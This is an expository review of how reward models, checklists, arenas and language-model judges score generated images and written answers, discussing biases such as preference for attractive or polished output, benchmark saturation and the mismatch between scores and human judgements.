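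The researchers call the effect a form of "censorship", though they grant that probably nobody intended it. Their example is a prompt for an anti-war picture showing the horror of war. DanceFlux returned a clean image with an inappropriately warm feeling, and HPSv3 scored it 15.0, the highest among the five generators' images. The researchers don't measure how critical an image is because they consider any such measure too subjective, so the example is only an illustration.

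Making pictures attractive by default is reasonable when the prompt leaves their look open. Most people want attractive pictures, and a developer with millions of users has to choose some default. Someone who types "a dog beside a bicycle" would be annoyed to get a murky, smeared picture. But these prompts specified the look, so the default shouldn't apply. A generator can also make attractive pictures by default and still follow requests for ugly ones. Nano Banana's ordinary pictures scored about as well as Flux Dev's, and it followed the ugly prompt 99% of the time.

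A better reply is that if only one request in a thousand asks for ugliness, a developer could reasonably accept failures there in exchange for better pictures everywhere else. Whether that trade is worth making depends on how common such requests are, which can't be learned from 300 prompts written by software. Nano Banana's result suggests that developers may not have to make the trade, though Google hasn't published enough about the model to show how it avoids doing so.

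### Detailed pictures that lose points

Scorers can also err in the other direction. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, presented at the 2025 ICCV computer-vision conference, Ba, Zhang and colleagues found that several scorers gave lower marks to richer, more detailed images. The researchers had a language model expand short prompts into elaborate ones, generated images from both versions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, and compared the average scores.

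| Scorer | Images from short prompts | Images from expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 |
| BLIP (image–text matching) | 0.831 | 0.757 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| HPS v2 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.555 | 6.780 |

The aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, scored the richer images higher, while all the others scored the simpler ones higher. The difference is tiny for HPS v2 and PickScore, so the pattern mainly reflects text matching.

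Ba and colleagues explain it with information theory. An image contains some information that it shares with the text and some that the text doesn't mention, such as texture, atmosphere and background. They approximate the CLIP score as

CLIP score ≈ shared information / √(information in the text × information in the image)

Suppose a prompt holds 4 units of information and two images both show all of it. The plain image holds 9 units and the detailed one 16. The plain image scores 4/√(4 × 9), or 0.67, and the detailed one 4/√(4 × 16), or 0.50. The detailed image scores a quarter lower even though it leaves nothing out. The formula is a loose analogy, since CLIP measures the angle between two lists of numbers, but it fits how CLIP learns. CLIP is trained to match each image with its own caption among many others, and a caption that mentions only a small part of an image looks like a poor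 match.

Another explanation is that the expanded prompts changed the content. If the language model adds a cat to the scene with the dog and the bicycle, or moves the umbrella out of view, the image should score lower on its match with the short prompt. The average scores can't separate the two explanations.

To avoid penalising detail, Ba and colleagues use two models. The first gives an "image-contained text" (ICT) score, which should reach its maximum once an image shows everything in the prompt, whatever else it shows. The second gives a preference score (HP) from the image alone. They multiply the two to get a combined score.

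They trained both models on about 360,000 sets of three images. Each set had two images from Pick-a-Pic, one that a user had chosen and one that the user had rejected, plus a new image made from an expanded prompt by a newer generator. The new image automatically received a containment label of 1. The chosen image's label was its CLIP score divided by a threshold and capped at 1. With a threshold of 0.32, for instance, CLIP scores of 0.24, 0.32 and 0.36 would give labels of 0.75, 1 and 1. The rejected image's label was calculated the same way but capped at the chosen image's label. The preference model learned to rank the new image first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

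The cap is a sensible idea, because beyond a certain point a higher text-match score may only mean a barer picture. The results are less convincing than they look, though:

| Scorer | Ranks the user's choice above the rejected image | Ranks the new image above the user's choice |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPS v2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
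| Text containment (ICT) | 64.7% | 100% |
| Preference (HP) | 65.0% | 100% |
| Combined | 66.4% | 100% |

Ba and colleagues report average accuracy nearly 10 percentage points higher than PickScore's. All of the gain comes from comparisons with the new images, which the researchers had defined as the best. A score of 100% on those comparisons may only mean that the models learned to recognise pictures from a newer generator. On the users' actual choices, the combined score is 8 points less accurate than PickScore.

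The result is also odd for a measure of containment, which should score two images about equally if both show everything in the prompt. The training labels already ranked the new image above the user's choice 99.9% of the time, which would mean that almost every picture users chose was missing part of its prompt. The containment score therefore probably includes some appeal, so the split is less clean than the two names suggest.

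Human ratings support the approach as a way of improving pictures. Ten people compared images for 300 prompts, judging both fidelity to the prompt and appeal. They preferred the generator trained on the containment score to the original 56% of the time, and the one trained on the preference score 71% of the time. The preference score doesn't take the prompt into account, so appeal seems to have strongly influenced their choices.

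Changing the weight of appeal can't fix both this problem and the one Guo and colleagues found, because more weight would raise the scores of detailed pictures but lower those of deliberately ugly ones. Extra detail is welcome when the prompt leaves room for it but a mistake when the prompt includes the word "simple", so a scorer has to determine from the prompt which case applies. Ba and colleagues show a few examples in which a generator trained on the containment score keeps to plain shapes when asked, but they don't measure how reliably it does so.

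### A polished answer to a different instruction

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) had already tested conflicts between appeal and instruction following in text. Their paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the answer that doesn't follow the instruction often has a more engaging tone or a better format.

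The researchers built the largest group of adversarial pairs, 134 of them, by matching each instruction with a similar but distinct one from the same collection. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger model or a person answered the similar one. If the original instruction asked for facts about Lisbon's trams, the pair might contain a clumsy answer about trams and an elegant one about ferries. For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction. For 47 more, GPT-4 wrote an answer that was meant to look good but be wrong. The researchers wrote the last 46 pairs by hand.

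To keep only the hard cases, the researchers then had four judges based on ChatGPT compare each candidate pair in both orders, and dropped any pair for which most of the eight verdicts were right. They inspected the remaining pairs and corrected or removed any without a clear answer. ChatGPT's poor results on the final set are therefore partly a product of this selection, which may also lower the scores of other judges that make similar errors.

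Members of the research team who hadn't written the pairs judged a sample, two to each pair, and agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs and 18 of 20 ordinary ones. In earlier preference datasets, people had agreed only 63% to 66% of the time. But these judges were experts who were asked which answer better followed the instruction. Voters asked only which answer they like might well choose the more elegant one, even if it disobeys the instruction.

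| Scorer (2023) | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told to pick the better answer | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4, with rules that put the instruction first | 95.5% | 80.8% |
| The same, writing out its reasoning before the verdict | 94.5% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4, with rules, its own criteria and its own answer for reference | 96.0% | 82.8% |
| AlpacaFarm reward model, trained on people's choices | 70.0% | 38.0% |
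| AlpacaFarm reward model, trained on language models' choices | 68.0% | 31.1% |

The rules made little difference on ordinary pairs but raised GPT-4's accuracy by almost 8 points on adversarial ones. This suggests that GPT-4 could already detect many of the errors and gave them more weight when instructed to. Asking it to reason first made it less accurate because, as Zeng and colleagues observed, its written reasoning often favored the polished answer even more.

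The reward models scored well below 50%. The second was right on only 18% of the pairs that set a weak model's answer against a better-written one, but on 60% of the pairs in which GPT-4 had written a deliberately wrong answer. Its choices seem to have depended on how well an answer was written and little on whether it answered the question.

### Newer judges and subtler violations

The strongest judges now come close to saturating LLMBar, according to *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which tested five judge models on it. Small judges still do poorly. *VERA* (2026), which periodically retrains a judge as the model it supervises changes, raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 60% to 65% for a judge with 8 billion parameters and from 57% to 70% for one with 14 billion. Both are still less accurate than GPT-4 was in 2023 without any special rules. The pairs also remain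 useful for checking new measures of judge quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared its own robustness measures against them and found that, across thirteen judges, those with more errors on LLMBar also did worse on the new measures.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses LLMBar's method in its Focus section. A language model slightly rewrites a user's prompt, and answers to the rewritten version become the wrong options. Another section, on precise instruction following, adds a demand that a program can check, such as "Answer without the letter u". Both sections offer one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%.

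| Scorer | Focus | Precise instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 98.4% | 66.3% |
| LMUnit (72 billion parameters) | 96.8% | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.2% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.1% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5% | 61.9% |

Reward models thus went from below chance on LLMBar to almost perfect on a task modelled on it. Some of this gain may come from tuning to the test. The original RewardBench, which many developers used, tested reward models on LLMBar, and Malik and colleagues see signs that outside developers' models had been fitted to RewardBench.

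The lower scores in the last column seem to come from judges missing the violations, which is easy to do when the violation is a single letter. They aren't evidence that judges favor polished answers, because the wrong answers there come from models responding normally, and nobody made them more attractive. Malik and colleagues also checked by hand that obeying the extra demand hadn't made the right answer worse in other ways.

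Wen and colleagues tried to remove appeal from the comparison. They collected 842 instructions with about five demands each, and had a single model write all the answers to each instruction to keep their style similar. People marked which demands each answer met. One answer ranked above another only if it met every demand the other met and at least one more. The researchers then discarded pairs in which the answers differed a lot in style or the lower-ranked one was better written.

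Even so, the judges did poorly. Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model that scored 98.4% on Focus, ranked the answers with a Kendall's tau of only 0.13, which would mean ordering about 57% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge in the study, reached 0.61 when it checked each demand separately, and people reached 0.76. Most judges did better checking demands separately than comparing whole answers. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 0.51 to 0.57, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.29 to 0.40. Newer models probably do better.

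The stronger judges, then, mainly struggled to notice when an answer broke one demand out of five, rather than to resist a polished answer to an entirely different question. Appeal can still mislead them, because a judge that overlooks a violation will choose based on the differences it does notice, which may well be tone or layout. LLMBar's violations are probably too obvious to measure this effect in strong judges, and Wen and colleagues removed the pairs that could have shown it. A harder version of LLMBar would put Wen and colleagues' subtle violations in the better-written answer, and add control pairs with the same violations in which both answers are equally well written.

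## Public image rankings compared with checklists of the prompt's demands

Judges of written answers usually caught more violations when they checked each demand separately. Some image benchmarks also use checklists to score each demand separately. These checklists measure instruction fidelity and include no question about whether the picture is attractive, so researchers can compare their scores with public votes. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) calls arena rankings, which are based on such votes, the "de facto gold standard" for comparing image models overall.

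*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared public arena rankings with checklist scores for 11 leading image systems. The team works at UCLA and Arena Intelligence, the company that runs one of the largest public arenas. They concluded that a high arena rank fails to predict fidelity, but their results support only a weaker claim.

### About thirty questions per prompt

Arena-T2I Hard consists of 310 prompts that visitors typed into the arena between January and March 2026. Ban and colleagues picked them by hand for difficulty, favouring long prompts with many separate demands, and the average prompt is about 430 words. One asks for a young woman with two pupils in each eye, a tattoo with specific wording on her right collarbone and a silver cross earring in her left ear, among much else. Google's Gemini 3 Pro turns each prompt into about 30 yes/no questions, and a vision-language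 model answers them for each image.

Many of the questions make sense only if some object is in the picture. If there is no cat, a judge who still has to say whether the cat is red may answer yes because something else is red. The scoring therefore fails a question automatically when an object it concerns is absent. Ban and colleagues illustrate the questions with the prompt "A red cat sitting on a blue chair". Suppose a generator draws a blue chair with a red cushion and no cat:

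| Question | Objects it needs | Every question answered separately | Automatic failures applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cat? | None | No | No |
| Is the cat red? | Cat | Yes, because of the cushion | No |
| Is there a chair? | None | Yes | Yes |
| Is the chair blue? | Chair | Yes | Yes |
| Is the cat sitting on the chair? | Cat and chair | No | No |
| Score | | 3/5 = 0.6 | 2/5 = 0.4 |

This rule also gives an object more weight when the prompt describes it in more detail, whether or not the user cares about it more. The prompt about the black dog, the red bicycle and the yellow umbrella against the wall would produce about nine questions. The dusk scene, which lacks the umbrella, fails the three about it (its presence, colour and position) and scores 0.67, while the flat, complete picture scores 1. If the prompt had just said "and an umbrella", there would be six questions and the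 dusk scene would score 0.83. Unrequested additions, such as a stray cat beside the dog, usually don't lower the score.

To test possible judges, a human annotator answered 1,810 such questions about 100 images made from ordinary arena prompts. Gemini 3 Flash, which scored the 11 systems, answered 93.0% correctly, and Qwen3.5-27B, which the researchers used for training, answered 91.9% correctly. A judge that always said yes would have scored about 70%, so accuracy on the demands that the images failed is more informative. These two judges caught between 81% and 85% of the failures, while an older model, Qwen3-VL-32B, caught only about half. All the images came from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a 2024 generator, so the judges could be more or less accurate on newer systems and longer prompts.

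The scores also depend on which model writes the questions. When Ban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write them instead, every system's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but no system moved more than one place in the ranking. Scores for individual prompts were less consistent between the two sets of questions, with an average correlation of 0.67 across the systems. The ranking is fairly dependable, but a score of 0.855 doesn't mean that a system meets 85.5% of users' demands in an absolute sense.

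### Eleven systems ranked two ways

Scores on Arena-T2I Hard ranged from 0.523 to 0.855. Ban and colleagues also tested the systems on DPG-Bench and DSG, two older checklist benchmarks with shorter prompts.

| System | Arena-T2I Hard | DPG-Bench | Arena score | Arena place, full list | Arena place, these 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 0.970 | 1244 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 0.965 | 1170 | 8 | 3 |
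| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.796 | 0.970 | 1242 | 4 | 2 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 0.956 | 1109 | 29 | 10 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 0.954 | 1132 | 21 | 7 |
| Nano Banana | 0.768 | 0.954 | 1152 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.722 | 0.959 | 1115 | 27 | 9 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 0.961 | 1148 | 17 | 6 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 0.947 | 1130 | 22 | 8 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 0.609 | 0.947 | 1151 | 15 | 5 |
| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 0.894 | 1049 | 42 | 11 |

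Ban and colleagues don't report a correlation between the checklist and the arena, so the one below is this reference's own calculation. Spearman's rank correlation compares each system's place in two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two places. Wan 2.6 and Nano Banana tie on the checklist, so each gets place 5.5. Going down the table, the differences are 0, 1, 1, 6, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2, 1, 5 and 0. Their squares add up to 76.5, so ρ = 1 − 459/1320, or about 0.65. (The exact treatment of ties gives the same figure to two decimals.)

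With only 11 systems, the correlation of 0.65 has a rough 95% interval of 0.1 to 0.9. This interval comes from the usual approximation, which converts 0.65 to 0.78 with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), or 0.69, and converts the results back. The correlation also depends heavily on single systems, rising to 0.79 without Recraft V4 and falling to 0.53 without Ideogram 3.

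The same method gives the correlations among all four measures:

| | Arena-T2I Hard | DPG-Bench | DSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPG-Bench | 0.83 | | |
| DSG | 0.77 | 0.92 | |
| Arena score | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The three fidelity tests agree more with one another than with the arena, as we would expect if votes also reflect something besides fidelity. But Gemini 3 Flash scored all three, so the shared judge may explain some of their agreement. With so few systems, the difference between 0.65 and 0.83 could easily be due to chance.

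The table shows a partial link between arena rank and fidelity, with some large exceptions. Recraft V4 is 29th in the arena but fourth on the checklist. HunyuanImage 3.0 is 15th in the arena but tenth of the 11 models on the checklist. It scored in the bottom three in every category of prompt, so no single weakness explains its low checklist rank.

The disagreement is harder to judge because the checklist ranks only 11 models and the arena ranks many more. Ban and colleagues' appendix describes Ideogram 3 as dropping from 42nd in the arena to last on the checklist, but it also has the lowest arena score of the 11. The differences in arena scores are also smaller than the places suggest. HunyuanImage 3.0 leads Recraft V4 by 42 points in the arena, so voters should prefer it only about 56% of the time, yet it meets far fewer of the checklist's demands (61%, compared with 79% for Recraft V4).

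However, the two scores come from different prompts. Most arena votes are on ordinary prompts, and the benchmark's prompts are about four times as long as those in a random arena sample. A system that follows short prompts well but long ones poorly could deserve both a high arena score and a low checklist score. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because arena scores correlate about equally with scores on DPG-Bench, whose prompts average 70 words. But DPG-Bench separates these systems poorly, with 10 of the 11 scoring between 0.947 and 0.970.

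Judges also scored images one at a time for the checklist, whereas arena visitors compared pairs. In *GenArena* (2026), a study of image editing, model rankings correlated with those of a public arena at 0.36 when a judge scored single images and at 0.86 when a judge compared pairs. The study used a different judge for each format, so format may not explain the whole difference, but some of the disagreement between a checklist and an arena could come from how images are judged rather than from what is being measured.

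A better test would use the images that people voted on. For each pair, researchers could record which image won and which met more of the prompt's demands. The rankings and checklists would then cover the same prompts, and the pairs in which the less faithful image won would show what voters preferred to fidelity.

Arenas can also ask visitors more than one question. *BAFIS* (2026) ran a small arena with 459 comparisons, in which visitors voted separately on bias, image quality and similarity to the prompt, giving a ranking for each. Visitors rated DALL·E 3 below FLUX.1-dev on image quality, and a single overall vote would have mixed that judgement with the other two.

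### Training on preference, fidelity or both

Ban and colleagues also used the scores as training targets. For each prompt, the generator makes 24 images. Training then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If a preference reward measures fidelity well, training on it should raise the checklist score too.

After 1,000 training steps on HPSv3 alone, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's HPSv3 score on new prompts was 33% higher, but its checklist score was about 14% lower. Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by 8% without raising HPSv3 or PickScore. The sizes of these percentages aren't comparable, because a preference score has no natural zero.

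An obvious remedy is to add the two rewards together, but the one that varies more will then dominate. Ban and colleagues instead normalised each reward within the group of 24 images before adding them:

Aₖ = (rₖ − μₖ) / (σₖ + ε)

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂

Here rₖ is an image's score on reward k, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward over the group. The small number ε prevents division by zero. The weights w₁ and w₂ were both 1. When A is positive, images like this one become more likely.

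Suppose that, within a group of images, the standard deviation is 2 for preference scores and 0.1 for checklist scores. One image is 0.1 above average on the checklist and 1 below average on preference. Its combined raw score is 0.9 below average, so training discourages it. After normalisation, the image scores +1 on the checklist and −0.5 on preference, for a total of +0.5, so training encourages it.

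On FLUX.1-dev, training on the checklist and PickScore together raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Training on PickScore alone lowered the checklist score by 1.1%. Training on the checklist alone raised that score by only 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Instruction fidelity and appeal can therefore improve together, even though training on only one reward may hurt the other.

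The normalisation probably didn't cause the gain in fidelity. In a separate comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Gemini 3 Flash chose the normalised version over the plain sum only 51.3% of the time overall. On fidelity, it chose the plain sum in 57.2% of the comparisons where software could extract a verdict from its written reasoning. Normalisation seems to have improved appeal but somewhat reduced fidelity.

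The conflict between rewards also depends on the generator. These are the scores on Arena-T2I Hard after training on different rewards:

| Training reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | 0.446 |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 | 0.468 |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 0.463 |
| ImageReward | 0.331 | 0.425 |
| Four preference rewards together | 0.322 | 0.461 |
| Checklist and PickScore | 0.405 | 0.529 |

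Training with HPSv3 lowered fidelity in one generator and raised it slightly in the other, while training with PickScore raised it slightly in both. Preference training therefore doesn't always reduce fidelity, but adding the checklist improved it far more than adding more preference rewards did.

People preferred the version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on both rewards to six alternatives in 64.1% of 1,899 votes, and to the untrained model in 55.9%. Voters judged overall preference, so the results don't show that people noticed the gain in fidelity.

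In a follow-up, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a new reward model on about 5 million arena votes. When they optimised FLUX.2-dev for that reward alone, or for PickScore alone, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then declined. Their full method adds a checklist, a penalty for unwanted additions when the prompt calls for a literal reading, and detectors for known tricks such as unrequested garbled text. If a detector finds a trick, the image loses any positive preference reward, but avoiding tricks adds no reward, so the generator can't raise its score by optimising for the detectors.

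This recipe raised FLUX.2-dev's score in the live arena by 69 points, enough to beat the original model in about 60% of votes. The comparison doesn't isolate the checklist's contribution, but it shows that a company can pursue arena votes and fidelity together, and that even a reward model trained on millions of votes can be a poor target by itself.

Improving fidelity can also lower preference scores even when no training is involved. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) checks each image against a fixed list of requirements, then edits or regenerates it if it fails. On a set of 200 prompts, this raised VQAScore from 0.856 to 0.896 but lowered ImageReward from 1.206 to 1.038 and HPSv3 from 11.01 to 10.61. When volunteers compared the refined images with the generator's ordinary output, the refined images won 54.1% of comparisons on prompt alignment and 51.3% on visual quality, counting ties as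 half. Neither result differed significantly from 50%, so the volunteers' judgments didn't confirm the drop in preference scores or clearly confirm the gain in fidelity.

### Fidelity scores that stop matching people

The volunteers' answers raise a doubt about fidelity scores. A score computed from questions about objects and colours relies on software to identify what is in the picture, even though it may look more objective than a vote.

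GenEval, a 2023 test of instruction fidelity, has 553 short prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions. An object detector trained on ordinary photographs looks for the requested objects, and CLIP identifies their colours. When GenEval came out, its verdicts matched human judgments on 83% of images, and on 91% of images where the human judges all agreed.

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer generators and more than 23,000 human annotations. Three people judged each image, answering one question about prompt alignment and another about image quality. Kamath and colleagues included the quality question to help annotators keep the two apart. The table shows the percentage of images that passed when the generators received the original prompts.

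| Generator | GenEval | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Nano Banana | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

GenEval's scores were nearly right for the oldest generators but much too low for the newer ones. Errors that large matter because papers often report improvements of only two or three points. They also changed the ranking: people rated Nano Banana highest, but GenEval placed it behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. A researcher who compared GenEval with an arena might therefore blame voters for a disagreement that GenEval's detector caused.

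Later evidence supports this. Mun and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review 227 of their images that GenEval had failed, and it judged that 190 (84%) met the prompt. In some cases GenEval's detector had missed an object, such as a toothbrush below a pizza. GPT-5.5 can be wrong too, and it reviewed only the failures, so 84% isn't GenEval's overall error rate.

GenEval had also become too easy. When the generators received expanded prompts, people passed about 95% or more of the images from FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Nano Banana. Other checklists are becoming too easy as well. In Wang, Li and colleagues' *UniGenBench++* (2025), ten leading models all met the same 46% of the individual requirements every time, so those requirements can't help rank them.

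GenEval 2 has 800 harder prompts, each with 3 to 10 elements such as an object, a colour or a spatial relation. In the human evaluation, the best generator got 85.3% of the elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. The second figure is close to the roughly 38% expected if each element independently had an 85.3% chance of being right. Under the same assumption, a system that scores 0.855 on Arena-T2I Hard would meet all of a prompt's 30 demands less than 1% of the time. Its errors are surely not independent, but most of its images probably still miss at least one demand.

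Kamath and colleagues replace the detector with a vision-language model that gives a probability for the correct answer to a question about each element. The geometric mean of these probabilities estimates whether the image matches the whole prompt. This measure ranked a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore. It ranks the generators much as people do but scores them too high, giving Nano Banana 44.6% where people gave 31.0%. Later scores on this measure may therefore also be too high, including the rise from 34% to 71% that Mun and colleagues report for their refinement method.

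Vision-language judges can also go out of date. Kamath and colleagues computed VQAScore with three judges released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each agreed well with people about generators older than the judge, but less well about newer ones. Asking a separate question about each element of the prompt reduced this decline, perhaps because a simple question about one object is easier to answer when the image is of an unfamiliar kind. Kamath and colleagues expect this measure may eventually drift too.

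Different fidelity measures do well on different tasks, even on images of the same age. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari et al., 2025) compared 12 automatic scores with human fidelity ratings of 2,400 images, mostly from early versions of Stable Diffusion and systems built on them. The table gives rank correlations for some of the scores. DA Score and TIFA, like VQAScore, rely on questions about the image.

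| Score | Colour | Texture | Position in the plane | Counting | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA Score | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| TIFA | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| VQAScore | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| ImageReward | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| PickScore | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

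No score was best throughout. ImageReward, which learned from people's preferences, predicted fidelity to the requested texture better than any question-based score, so a score's label is a poor guide to what it measures. The aesthetic predictor's near-zero correlations with the human ratings are good evidence that beauty did not strongly influence people's judgements of fidelity, as long as the predictor captures beauty reasonably well.

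Fidelity scores can also be checked against error counts instead of human ratings. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) grouped images by how many errors each made with respect to its prompt, then tested whether fidelity scores fell as the errors increased. For the prompt "a Christmas tree with lights and a teddy bear", a picture without the bear has one error, however pretty it is. CLIP's simple match score averaged 71 out of 100 for ordering the images correctly, and the best question-based method reached 80. CLIP was better than the question-based methods at giving clearly different scores to images with different errors. The scoring methods tested are now old, but researchers could apply the same test to the images behind the Arena-T2I Hard scores. Counting the errors in a sample from Recraft V4 and HunyuanImage 3.0 would show whether the largest disagreements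 with the arena come from the images or from the judge that scored them.

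## What language-model judges reward in written answers

Papers on chatbots often have a model judge compare answers without a checklist, then present a chatbot's win rate as evidence of better alignment. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined what determines these verdicts. The judge models they used are long out of date, but the researchers tried to split verdicts on text into separate qualities, and their results show how hard that is.

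### Five criteria from one judge

The researchers used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena, a public arena for text. A judge compares each model's answer with one from GPT-4 on a five-point scale. Feuer and colleagues rewrote the instructions so that the judge first compared the answers on five criteria and then gave an overall verdict:

- Correctness: the facts are right and the answer follows all the prompt's instructions.
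- Completeness: the answer contains everything its audience needs to understand it.
- Safety: if part of the request is harmful, the answer covers only the safe parts.
- Conciseness: the answer doesn't ramble.
- Style: the writing is varied, creative and friendly, without formulaic lists or summaries.

The correctness score combines instruction fidelity with factual accuracy, so the study can't separate the two. The judge was instructed not to mix criteria and to call a tie when in doubt.

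Factor analysis looks for a small set of underlying variables, called factors, that could produce the correlations among a larger set of scores. A score's loading on a factor is, here, its correlation with that factor, and its communality is the share of its variation that all the factors together explain. Feuer and colleagues applied factor analysis to 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o, leaving out the overall verdicts, and named the three factors they found.

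| Criterion | "Quality" | "Accuracy" | "Brevity" | Communality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 | 0.93 |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.87 |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

A communality is the sum of the squared loadings, so for safety it is 0.10² + 0.18² + 0.02², or 0.04. The loadings also imply a correlation between any two criteria, found by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the results. This correlation is 0.90 for style and completeness, 0.81 for style and correctness, and 0.14 for style and safety. For style and conciseness it is −0.29, so the judge tended to prefer the style of the answer it found more long-winded, although its instructions asked for writing without padding.

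### A halo, or answers that are good all round

The correlation of 0.90 between style and completeness scores looks like a halo effect. The style criterion covers vocabulary and tone, while completeness covers missing information, and one judge scored both in a single response.

But some of the answers were bad in every way and deserved low marks on all three criteria. The models in the study ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125m, a tiny 2022 model whose answers to hard questions are likely to be wrong, incomplete and badly written. To tell deserved low marks from a halo effect, the researchers would have needed a second method, such as having human experts rate the same answers.

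Safety's low communality can be explained by the questions, without assuming that the judge is indifferent to harm. Arena-Hard's questions are mostly technical, and the example that Feuer and colleagues print asks how to build a chatbot that answers questions from spreadsheets and PDF files. Neither of the two answers being compared is likely to be dangerous, so a judge following its instructions would call a tie on safety, and this restriction of range would keep safety's correlations with the other qualities low. A separate quality ought to have low correlations with the others anyway, although Feuer and colleagues call safety's independence troubling. It would be troubling if the judge ignored safety when a question did raise it, but these questions hardly test that.

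*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up a year later, supports the mundane explanation. It tested four judges on the same five criteria. In one set of comparisons, GPT-3.5 gave no usable verdict on safety 33% of the time, often writing "N/A", compared with 0.1% of the time for correctness. GPT-4o-mini almost always gave a safety verdict, though that may only mean it called ties more readily.

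The follow-up also found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, again with OPT-125m in the pool. Asking about correctness, conciseness and style in separate calls changed the scores a lot but left the ranking of models much the same. The researchers conclude that scoring everything at once didn't cause the overlap between criteria. This doesn't quite follow, because the ranking of models could stay the same while correlations across individual answers fell. Separate calls weakened those correlations in Sunkavalli's essay study.

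Researchers add to the confusion by defining the criteria differently. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) compared how three papers had judges rate the fluency of the same news summaries. One gave no definition, another wrote its own, and the third labelled the bottom of its scale "disfluency", a term for interruptions in speech. The scales ran from 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. If judges then mix fluency with relevance, it is partly because of how they were asked to rate it.

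### From five verdicts to one

Across the models in the 2024 study, average style scores had a correlation of 0.999 with average overall scores. The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. These figures are averages over four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Style, completeness and correctness were so closely related that a judge relying on any one of them would produce high correlations for all three, so the correlations don't show that style decided the verdicts. The averages also hide much variation. In the follow-up, Feuer and colleagues tried to predict each overall verdict from the judge's own five scores, including squared terms and interactions. The scores left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B in its worst configuration.

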